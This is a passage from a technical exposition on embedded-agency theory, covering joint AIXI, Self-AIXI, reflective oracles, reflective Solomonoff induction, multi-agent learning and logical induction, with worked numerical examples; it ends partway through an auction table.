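2. Approximate the mixture from below. When it gives more than $2^{-n}$ to the string followed by some bit, add the opposite bit to the string.
3. Repeat step 2 for as long as possible. Every addition abandons more than $2^{-n}$ of the total weight, so there are fewer than $2^n$ additions.

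When the additions stop, the two possible continuations have a combined weight of at most $2^{1-n}$. The string itself has much more weight, because a short program that contains $n$ can carry out these steps, print the string as it goes, and then search forever for another bit to add. For $n=100$, the continuations have a combined weight of at most $2^{-99}$, while $n$ takes only about 13 bits to write down, plus a constant. The mixture therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to the string ending there. The adversary joins many such strings and uses their bits as the actions, each followed by a percept that copies it.

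Lattimore and colleagues note that the mixture can still be used to pick the right bit despite this failure, because the correct percept's probability stays above a positive constant. But an agent that plans with the mixture counts no reward after a history ends, so it will undervalue its future.

### Normalising the mixture

Solomonoff dealt with the probability that the sequence ends by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities. If the correct percept has probability 0.3, the wrong one has 0.001, and the sequence ends with probability 0.699, normalising raises the probability of the correct percept to $0.3/0.301$, or about 0.997.

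Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 10, also from Lattimore and colleagues, covers any sequence in which a computable rule correctly predicts certain bits and always specifies which bits it will predict. On those bits, the normalised mixture's probability for the correct value converges to 1, even if an adversary chooses all the other bits. Theorem 11 applies this result to agents. The normalised joint mixture learns to predict the percepts in any deterministic environment that AIXI's mixture contains, whatever actions the agent takes.

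The proof compares the total weight of all programs whose output begins with a given string to the total weight of those that print exactly that string and stop. Along any infinite sequence, the second total shrinks toward zero relative to the first. Cutting off a program where it first breaks the rule turns it into one that prints a string and stops. The programs that predict the wrong bit are therefore eventually outweighed by those that predict the right one.

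These theorems give no rate of convergence, unlike the usual error bound for Solomonoff induction. They also don't cover environments that involve chance, such as a Newcomb predictor that is right 99% of the time. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably doesn't extend to these, but the question is open. When the agent plays against a copy of itself, the theorems cover only the moves it actually makes, so an agent that has always defected may be wrong about what would happen if it cooperated.

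Wyeth and Hutter also mention an alternative mixture, which updates each hypothesis's weight based only on how well that hypothesis predicted the percepts, given the actions. This mixture dominates AIXI's, so it avoids the failure in Theorem 8. In the copy game, considering an action would no longer shift weight between the cooperative and the defecting program. But the average of those two hypotheses is itself a hypothesis, and it predicts that the moves will match 90% of the time. The alternative mixture therefore gives some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning.

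Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce the adversary's sequences when it chooses its own actions. Those sequences must be uncomputable, so the agent would not produce one if, for instance, it settled into always cooperating with its copy. The whole history would then be computable, and the ordinary guarantee for Solomonoff induction would apply. But the agent's choices may well be uncomputable in general, so it might still produce the adversary's sequences. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

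### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, separate the two kinds of prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture over environments, $\xi$, and another over policies, $\zeta$, which predicts its own actions:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

The weight $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ of a policy rises when the agent takes an action that the policy made likely. $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value of $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$, so its formula has a single maximum, while AIXI's has one for every remaining turn.

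Suppose an agent can go to a kiosk for a reward of 4, or to a workshop, where it can work for a reward of 10 or nap for nothing. AIXI values the workshop at 10 because it assumes it will make the best choice once it is there. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 30% chance of working, it values the workshop at 3 and goes to the kiosk. Above 40%, it would choose the workshop. Once inside, it would always work, since 10 is more than 0. Its actions are therefore at least as good as it predicts, and it updates its policy mixture on the improvement. Unlike AIXI, it can revise its assumptions about its own later behaviour.

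Catt and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the expected gap between the value of Self-AIXI's policy under $\xi$ and that of AIXI's policy, which is the best possible, tends to 0 as the history grows. This holds in every environment in the class. A further theorem extends the result to rewards in the true environment, provided that $\xi$'s predictions of what would happen there under AIXI's policy also become accurate.

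One assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its expected behaviour must not fall much further short of the optimum after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. The kiosk example shows why the proof needs such a condition. Suppose the mixture contains two policies that both go to the kiosk. If they were in the workshop instead, one would work (weight 0.3) and the other would nap (weight 0.7). Self-AIXI goes to the kiosk every day. Both policies predict this equally well, so their weights never change, and the agent never discovers that it would have worked. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments, but have not proved it.

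They also compared approximate versions of the two agents in five small games, with one run of 10,000 steps per game. Both agents planned by simulating possible futures. The AIXI version chose its simulated actions at random, while the Self-AIXI version took them from a learned model of its own behaviour. Self-prediction clearly helped in three games and made little difference in the other two. In a maze, for example, the Self-AIXI version averaged a reward of 1.08 per step at the end, against −1.0 for the AIXI version. These results are evidence that self-prediction can make planning more efficient. They don't show that it solves problems like Newcomb's, because none of the games involved a copy or a predictor.

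This self-model may not help against a copy. Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent in its prior, so learning about its own tendencies gives it no information about the other machine's. If it treats the other machine's move as independent of its own, it will defect, even if it predicts its own move perfectly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) similarly observes that one way of defining its action values would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal reasoner rather than an evidential one.

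The convergence proof also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that Self-AIXI's own policy is one of the policies in its mixture $\zeta$. Otherwise $\zeta$ might never learn to predict the agent. Catt and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding the missing member to the class, giving it some weight and rescaling the other weights. This works for the environment mixture, since adding a mixture to its own class leaves the mixture unchanged. But adding the agent's policy changes $\zeta$, which can change the agent's policy.

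Suppose again that the agent gives itself a 30% chance of working. Its policy is to go to the kiosk, and to work if it ever finds itself in the workshop. The designer adds this policy with a weight of 0.2. The predicted chance of working rises to $0.8\times0.3+0.2=0.44$, which makes the workshop worth 4.4. The agent now goes there instead of the kiosk, so the added policy is no longer its own. A second addition would fix this small case, but a general solution needs a class of policies that already contains whatever policy the agent derives from it. Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* later did, using reflective oracles.

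## Building a hypothesis class that contains the agent

Self-AIXI needs a class of policies that already contains whatever policy it derives from that class. Giving the members of the class more computing power does not achieve this. Suppose that hypotheses can use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program stops. They can then compute every prediction of ordinary Solomonoff induction, so the ordinary predictor becomes one of the hypotheses. But a mixture over these stronger hypotheses is harder to compute than any of them, so it is again missing from its own class. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that the same thing happens with every deterministic oracle.

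A reflective oracle avoids the problem by answering some questions at random. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in *Reflective Oracles*. Programs can query the oracle about the output probabilities of other programs, including programs that query the same oracle.

### What the oracle must answer

A question to the oracle consists of a program $M$, a history $x$ and a threshold $p$. It asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$ after reading $x$. If $M$ always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules.

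| Probability that $M$ outputs 1 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Above $p$ | Always yes |
| Below $p$ | Always no |
| Exactly $p$ | Yes or no at random, with any odds |

Some programs run forever without output. For these, there must be a number $q$ such that the oracle says yes to every threshold below $q$ and no to every threshold above it, with

$$P(M\text{ outputs }1)\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-P(M\text{ outputs }0)$$

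Suppose that $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. Then $q$ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so every program's output probabilities add up to 1. These are called the program's completed probabilities.

A program can find $q$ by repeated halving. It asks about the threshold 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow $q$ to an interval about 0.001 wide, and none of them requires running $M$. Two programs can therefore each learn what the other is likely to do without simulating each other forever.

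### A program that defies the oracle

A program can still try to do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts. Let $M$ query the oracle on whether $M$ itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. $M$ can refer to itself because, by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can contain its own code. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-a$, which can be above, below or equal to one half.

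1. If $1-a$ is above one half, the oracle must always say yes. Then $a=1$ and $1-a=0$, which is not above one half.
2. If $1-a$ is below one half, the oracle must always say no. Then $a=0$ and $1-a=1$, which is not below one half.
3. If $1-a$ is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. Then $a=\tfrac12$, which is consistent.

So every reflective oracle must answer this question by a fair coin toss, and $M$ outputs 1 half the time. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same argument shows that $M$ outputs 1 exactly 30% of the time.

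Every predictor is wrong about the contrary box in a diagonal problem because the predictor has to name one colour. Here the prediction is a probability, and $M$ can only check whether that probability is above or below a threshold. At the one value where doing the opposite of the prediction would produce a contradiction, the result of the check carries no information.

### Why such an oracle exists

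Changing one answer can change the behaviour of many programs, so it is not obvious that one oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once. The proof involves finding a set of answers that needs no correction.

With the defiant program alone, the rules determine which corrected values can replace each value of $a$. If $a$ is below one half, $M$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the corrected value is 1. If $a$ is above one half, the corrected value is 0. At exactly one half, every value from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph of corrected against original values is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at $a = 1/2$ and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where the two values are equal, crosses the vertical part. If the oracle had to give a definite answer in a tie, the vertical part would be missing and the diagonal would never meet the graph.

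The general proof does the same with two infinite tables. One lists the probability of a yes to each question, and the other the completed output probabilities of each program at each stage of its run. The correction rules work one step at a time. When a program is about to toss a coin, it gets the average of the values for its two possible next stages. When it is about to consult the oracle, it gets an average weighted by the first table. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some pair of tables is a permitted correction of itself. The theorem applies because any average of two permitted corrections, or any limit of them, is also permitted. Economists use the same theorem to prove that games have Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

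### Solomonoff induction over oracle programs

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) rebuilds both theories over programs that can consult a reflective oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stresses that the predictor still has to be built as a mixture over all the oracle programs, because the oracle is not itself the predictor.

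This mixture can itself be an oracle program. It finds each hypothesis's completed probabilities by halving, multiplies them by the hypothesis's weight and adds up the results. However, the usual simplicity weights can only be approximated from below and add up to less than 1. To predict the next symbol, the program has to divide by the probability of the history so far, and dividing by a number known only from below gives no usable lower bound. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, solves this with a program that contains its own code. The program queries the oracle for its own completed probability of the history and divides by that. The result may differ slightly from the mixture but never gives a sequence less probability than the mixture does.

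The predictor is therefore in its own hypothesis class. Even when its data come from a program that queries the predictor, its prior still has a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns nonzero probability to the true source of the data.

Kusum, in a fellowship project that Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar supervised, studies an agent that predicts its actions and percepts together. Without an oracle, the normalised joint mixture learns deterministic rules, such as "each percept copies the preceding action", but it is not known whether it also learns rules that involve chance. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns both kinds of rule, whatever process chooses the actions.

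The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis. Wherever the rule says something, the hybrid follows the rule, and everywhere else it copies the predictor's own forecasts. The reflective class contains this hybrid because its programs can look those forecasts up. The predictor can't do much worse than any hypothesis in its class, and it differs from the hybrid only where the rule applies, so its errors there must be limited. If $d_t$ is the gap between the predictor's probability and the rule's at step $t$ (zero where the rule is silent), then

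$$2\,E\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big]\le(K+C)\ln2$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and $C$ is a constant that depends on the predictor. For a 1,000-bit rule, ignoring $C$, the squared errors add up to at most 347 on average. The predictor would be off by more than 0.1 at most about 35,000 times. The theorems for the normalised mixture gave no such rate. Like them, however, the bound covers only the history that actually happens.

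Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence, including one that an agent partly writes. If the predictor keeps giving probabilities near 70%, about 70% of those bits are 1 in the long run. But the theorem pools all the bits with similar forecasts, so an agent could overestimate how often it will act in some way if it underestimated how often some percept will occur by as much.

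### Choosing an action with one question

An agent that can calculate the value of each action to any accuracy can still get stuck on a tie. *Reflective Oracles* gets around this by turning the choice into a question. For two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ between 0 and 1, let $E$ be a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

$E$ outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. Suppose action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, rescaled to utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Then $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.4, the oracle answers no, and the agent takes the 20 dollars. In a tie the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. With more than two actions, the agent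 compares each one with the best so far.

This agent is a short program that consults the oracle and always stops, so another agent's hypotheses can include it as an ordinary part of the world. Reflective AIXI applies the same method to AIXI's long-run values, but replaces AIXI's mixture with the reflective mixture.

When two such agents play Matching Pennies, each shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, the second if they differ. If either agent were certain to show heads, the other could exploit it. The only consistent solution is that both agents are indifferent and the oracle answers each one's question by a fair coin toss. Both agents therefore play the equilibrium strategy without deciding to randomise. *Reflective Oracles* proves that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium.

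### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding the oracle's answers, but some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an ordinary program can produce estimates of every answer that converge to the correct value. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) compares such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. At first, it seemed possible that the oracle's answers were harder to compute than anything in the usual ranking of uncomputable problems.

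The program searches through partial oracles. At level $k$, a partial oracle assigns a probability to each of the first $k$ questions, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The search runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether the assigned answers break any rule. If a program queries the oracle about a question outside the list, the search treats the program as having stopped without an output. When a partial oracle passes, the search extends it to one more question with finer rounding. If no extension passes, the search goes back and tries another partial oracle.

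A true reflective oracle, suitably rounded, passes the check at every level, so the search can always go deeper. Each level has only finitely many partial oracles, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The choice at each level therefore eventually settles, and the settled choices approach a reflective oracle. The proof shows what is possible, but the method is impractical because even rounding to multiples of $2^{-10}$ allows about $10^{30}$ ways to answer the first ten questions.

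With such an oracle, an agent that takes exactly the best action under the reflective mixture is limit computable too. It doesn't need the small margin of error that Leike and Hutter had to allow AIXI, because the oracle breaks ties between equally good actions.

### Games between agents that learn about each other

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start an infinitely repeated game without knowing each other's strategies. They proved that if each player's beliefs give some weight to what the others actually do, the players learn to predict one another and come close to a Nash equilibrium. Such beliefs are hard to find because each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs have to cover the other players' best responses to their own beliefs.

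A small hypothesis class can contain the agent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, consider players who cooperate until some round $t$ or until anybody defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. Against any mixture of such players, one of the same strategies is a best response. But a player who considers only these strategies can't recognise an opponent who does anything else.

The class of all strategies that oracle programs can compute is far larger. It includes every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* proves that when players know the game and it repeats, those who maximise expected reward under these beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. It also proves a result for players who use Thompson sampling in any computable game, even if they don't know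 its rules or that other players exist. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. This keeps the agent exploring, which a pure maximiser may stop doing too early. The probability that each player is within any given positive margin of a best response approaches 1, and some limit-computable strategies achieve this.

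The authors presented an earlier version of the work at a conference in 2016. They later said that this version concentrated on unknown games, and so did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly.

The reflective class violates an assumption of one of the theorems that seem to rule out such classes. The theorem, by John Nachbar, assumes that every random strategy in a class has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the random one takes fairly often. But the reflective class contains a strategy that in round $t$ queries the oracle about what the $t$-th program will do and does the opposite, so every deterministic program at some point takes an action that this strategy never takes.

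Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs in Matching Pennies, the players will almost never be exactly indifferent, so they will have no reason to randomise and will fail to predict each other. The reply is that the oracle decides how to complete programs that never stop, and these completions influence the players' beliefs. This can shift the value of each action by just enough to make the players indifferent again. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes their indifference depend on their beliefs about programs with no output.

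### Supplying Self-AIXI's missing assumption

Self-AIXI's convergence proof assumes that the agent's mixture of policies includes the agent's own policy. If the mixture contains every program that can query a reflective oracle, it already includes that policy. This is because the policy is itself such a program: it looks up the mixture's predictions, calculates the value of each action and queries the oracle to find which is higher.

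Theorem 30 of *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* states this for an agent when an ordinary computer can calculate its environment mixture to any required accuracy. Such a mixture can't cover all the environments with computable probabilities, because no program can list them all. Theorem 31 removes this restriction by letting the environments consult the same oracle as the policies. The completed oracle programs can be listed, and the class then includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

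The convergence proof's other assumption is about how well Self-AIXI would do after taking actions it avoids, and neither theorem establishes it. The paper calls this assumption "reasonable off-policy", describes it as slightly unnatural, and notes that nobody has shown that it holds for any pair of policy and environment classes.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example of how the condition can fail, credited to a forum user called Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and could easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying is worth 5, arriving 10 and drowning −100. Unless the agent is more than about 95% sure that it will swim, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

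### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's own proposal in that post is an agent called self-reflective AIXI. It uses a single reflective mixture $\xi$ over the whole history of actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does without an oracle. After the history $h$, it takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a}\;E_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h\,a\Big]$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the weight of the reward in turn $i$. The agent treats its next action as evidence about everything else, including its later actions, and plans only one step ahead. Because $\xi$ contains a program for the agent itself, the standard convergence theorems apply to its predictions, which they don't for joint AIXI.

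The agent can also learn that it will not always control its own actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear accident, in which radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 10, misbehaving there is worth −20, and the radiation makes the robot misbehave half the time. AIXI assumes it will take the best action on every later turn, so it values entering at 10 and keeps going back. Self-reflective AIXI learns from its record that it misbehaves in that room, values entering at −5, and stays out. Because it predicts its own future actions, it does this without a separate component for detecting radiation.

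The agent is closely related to Self-AIXI, which has separate mixtures for its policy and its environment. Wyeth shows that, over oracle programs, the product of the two mixtures and the single joint mixture agree up to a constant factor, so each agent can learn what the other assumes. Wyeth concludes that the difference between them matters surprisingly little. That seems right over a long history, but before there is much evidence, a constant factor can be large enough to decide what the agent does.

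Wyeth also tried to prove that self-trust is enough for good behaviour. According to his theorem, an agent's policy is close to optimal if the agent is nearly certain that it will keep choosing by its present rule in a known deterministic environment. He has since added a note that the proof is broken and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated. The gap concerns actions the agent does not take, which are hard to evaluate, as the swimmer example shows. If the agent is nearly certain that its rule keeps it on shore, jumping would be evidence that it is not following the rule. It would then have to evaluate the jump using its few remaining hypotheses, and in those it may drown.

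The same difficulty returns if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost sure of its next action. The mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero, which an agent in the five-and-ten problem might do. But a positive probability doesn't guarantee sensible expectations about an action the agent almost never takes. Wyeth leaves open what would happen in this case.

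### Which oracle the agents share

The rules for a reflective oracle don't determine its answers uniquely. Suppose two agents want to meet and can each go north or south. If both go north they get 2 each, if both go south they get 1 each, and if they miss each other they get nothing. In the game's three equilibria, both go north, both go south, or each goes north with probability one third, for an average of two thirds each. *Reflective Oracles* proves that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. With some oracles, then, two agents that reason perfectly will go south every time and get only 1 each, and each will be right to go south given the oracle's answers about the other.

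The oracle therefore already contains part of the solution to the game before either agent starts to reason. The agents also have to consult the same oracle, or at least oracles that answer consistently about each other, though their priors can differ. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* concedes that it is hard to see what would justify a shared oracle among separate players. It suggests, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might have something like one. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that only predicts itself. Such an agent can use one oracle for its policy and its environment, and the convergence results should still hold if the real environment never consults an oracle.

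Some reflective oracles also contain information that no computer could produce. If a program never stops, the oracle may complete its output in any way, so for any probability distribution, some reflective oracle gives its users access to that distribution. A designer who wants to approximate these agents has to pick one of the limit-computable oracles.

### Whether a finite machine could have one

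Wyeth calls the construction unrealistic and considers it a model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. He no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain directly how an agent should use limited computing power. An agent with an oracle has no reason to use a calculator or a scratchpad, or to decide whether a question is worth the time it takes to answer.

A finite machine can work out the answers to a small enough set of questions. *Reflective Oracles* considers $n$ questions about programs that each consult the oracle at most $B$ times and only ask questions from the same list. It converts these into a game with $n(2B+1)$ players, whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. Ten questions with up to three consultations each would need 70 players, and any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria could then be used. This method could in principle handle two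 agents that know each other's code and play a single simple game.

A universal learner's mixture includes every program, so its questions never form a finite list. An AIXItl that considered only programs of limited length would have a finite list, but the list would grow exponentially with the length limit. The list would also have to include questions about AIXItl itself, which runs for far longer than any program it considers.

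## Modelling oneself with finite computation

An agent with a reflective oracle can look up its own action probabilities, but an agent on an ordinary computer has to estimate them or find a way to choose well without them. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) show why this is hard with a small problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. In each round, the agent can take a safe option, which pays 0.5, or a risky one. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program takes the safe option in that round and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes the risky option always gets nothing.

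The prediction "safe" is correct for a program that always plays safe, so this is not a diagonal problem. But it defeats an agent that knows every consequence of its own code and picks whichever option it knows to be worth more. If the agent knew it would play safe, it would know the risky option was worth 1 and take that instead. If it knew it would take the risky option, it would know that option was worth 0 and play safe. The contradiction depends on the agent being certain, so one remedy is to have it use probabilities instead.

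### Beliefs as market prices

Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about mathematical facts. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaces these laws with a weaker requirement, described in terms of a market.

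Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence in some formal language. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 70%. A slow theorem prover publishes its results as the days pass. By day $n$ it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders to buy and sell. A trader is *efficient* if its running time on day $n$ is bounded by a polynomial in $n$.

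Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem prover has published the proof, say on day 10, every share is certainly worth a dollar, so the trader makes 50 cents a day from then on. It never risked more than about 5 dollars, and its profit has no limit. In general, a trader *exploits* the market if the set

$$\{\text{value of its holdings on day }n\text{ in world }W\}$$

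has a lower bound but no upper bound, where $n$ covers all days and $W$ all the assignments of true and false that the theorems published by day $n$ still allow. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

A trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. If the theorem prover then outputs "A or B", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

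This requirement forces the prices to follow any pattern that an efficient trader could spot. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs for an enormous time. For each input $n$, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem that is quick to write down but takes a very long time to check. If its price on day $n$ kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy each time, wait for the proof and keep the difference. The price on day $n$ therefore approaches 1 as $n$ grows, long before the theorem prover has run the program. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

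*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way for an agent to have graded confidence about an unfamiliar program before it has a proof. Logical induction also avoids the budget gap that stops AIXItl's candidates from simulating a copy. For each round $n$ of the copy game, the sentence "the two machines make the same move in round $n$" is a theorem and quick to write down, so the probability assigned to it approaches 1 however long the machines take to run.

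### What the market believes about its own prices

The prices are the output of a program, so the language contains sentences about them, such as "today's price of A is above 70 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to price these sentences correctly. Their result covers any sequence of sentences that is quick to write down, and the claim, on each day $n$, that the $n$th sentence's price that day lies in some range. The price of this claim approaches 1 over the days when the sentence's price is inside the range by some small margin, and 0 over the days when it is outside by such a margin. The margin may shrink to zero over time.

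The probability a logical inductor gives a sentence today also approaches the probability it expects to give it at a given later date, so it doesn't give 30% while expecting to give 60% next month. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 95%, it gives the sentence at least 95% now, even if its current unconditional probability is low.

The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is 40 cents, so traders should buy. At 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the size of each order to change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader might buy $10(0.5-x)$ shares at a price of $x$ dollars, selling when this number is negative and doing nothing at exactly 50 cents.

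"Logical Induction" considers a sequence of sentences, one for each day, each saying that its own price that day is below 50 cents. It proves that the price approaches 50 cents, or 80 cents if the threshold is 80. The paper compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give *this very claim* less than 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, your confidence is above 80% and the claim is false, but if you come to doubt it, the claim becomes true. Your belief should end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

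A reflective oracle handles the same sentence by randomising its answer, but a computable logical inductor doesn't have to. Each day the inductor gives the sentence a definite price, and the sentence is either true or false, yet no efficient trader can find a pattern in the days on which it is true.

The paradoxical sentences also limit self-trust. If such a sentence is about its price on a later day, it is false whenever that price is 50 cents or more. On the supposition that the price will be that high, the inductor should therefore give the sentence almost no probability, whatever price it later assigns. The precise self-trust theorem allows this exception by using a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one.

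Self-confirming sentences cause a different difficulty. If a sentence says "my price today is *above* 50 cents", then prices near 0 and near 1 are both right, and the requirement about traders allows both. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues more generally that a public prediction that accounts for its own effects usually has several correct values, and that choosing among them "is an act". The choice can matter a great deal if an agent acts on its own predictions.

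### How to compute the prices, and how slowly they improve

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such a market for any theorem prover.

1. List all the efficient traders, and add one more to the active list each day.
2. Give each trader a budget. Scale down any order that could take its losses past the budget, and stop it once they reach that limit.
3. Combine all the traders, at all budgets, into one large trader. Trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets the weight $2^{-k-b}$.
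4. On day $n$, search for prices at which the large trader's orders could gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.
5. Post these prices and go on to the next day.

Step 4 always succeeds because of a fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to a rule that raises the price of every sentence the large trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell. Since the trader's orders change continuously with prices, there is some set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for a full dollar, or sells it for nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds prices close enough to these, which keeps the large trader's total gain over all time below a dollar. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the large trader would too, so none does.

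The algorithm is computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They don't state its running time, which depends on details such as the order of the search. The reasoner has to assign prices to all the sentences the active traders bet on, and it can't focus on the one sentence that matters for its next choice.

No program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in each provable sentence. Suppose one could calculate, for every provable sentence, the days after which its price stays above 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on. We could then decide whether a given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is below any of these thresholds after the corresponding day. A sentence without a proof always fails this check eventually, because its price settles below 1. But no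 program can decide provability, so these days can't be computed.

The prices converge to very good values. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the limiting prices for a sequence of unexplained bits are never less than some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives. But an agent has to act on the prices of a particular day, and theorems about the limit guarantee nothing about that day's prices.

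### Testing hypotheses by their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues start from the agent's choices instead of its beliefs. Their boundedly rational inductive agent faces a series of decision problems with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, a *hypothesis* recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward $e_t$. Oesterheld and colleagues impose two conditions.

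- **No overestimation.** If $r_t$ is the reward received, the average of $e_t-r_t$ must not stay above zero in the long run.
- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit.

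A hypothesis doesn't have to describe the world or the agent. It can just be "take the safe option and expect a reward of 0.5". If that is always right, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's own estimate must eventually stay at 0.5 or more. The agent must then earn that much on average, or it would be overestimating.

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount, so even a hypothesis that has lost everything eventually gets another test.

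This example uses the Simplified Adversarial Offer with three hypotheses. *Steady* recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. *Bold* recommends the risky option and promises 1. *Modest* recommends the safe option and promises 0.4. Before round $t$, each receives an allowance of $1/t$, and Steady wins ties.

| Round | Steady's bid | Bold's bid | Modest's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
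| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.4 | Bold | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4 | Steady | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.4 | Bold | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Steady | 0.5 |
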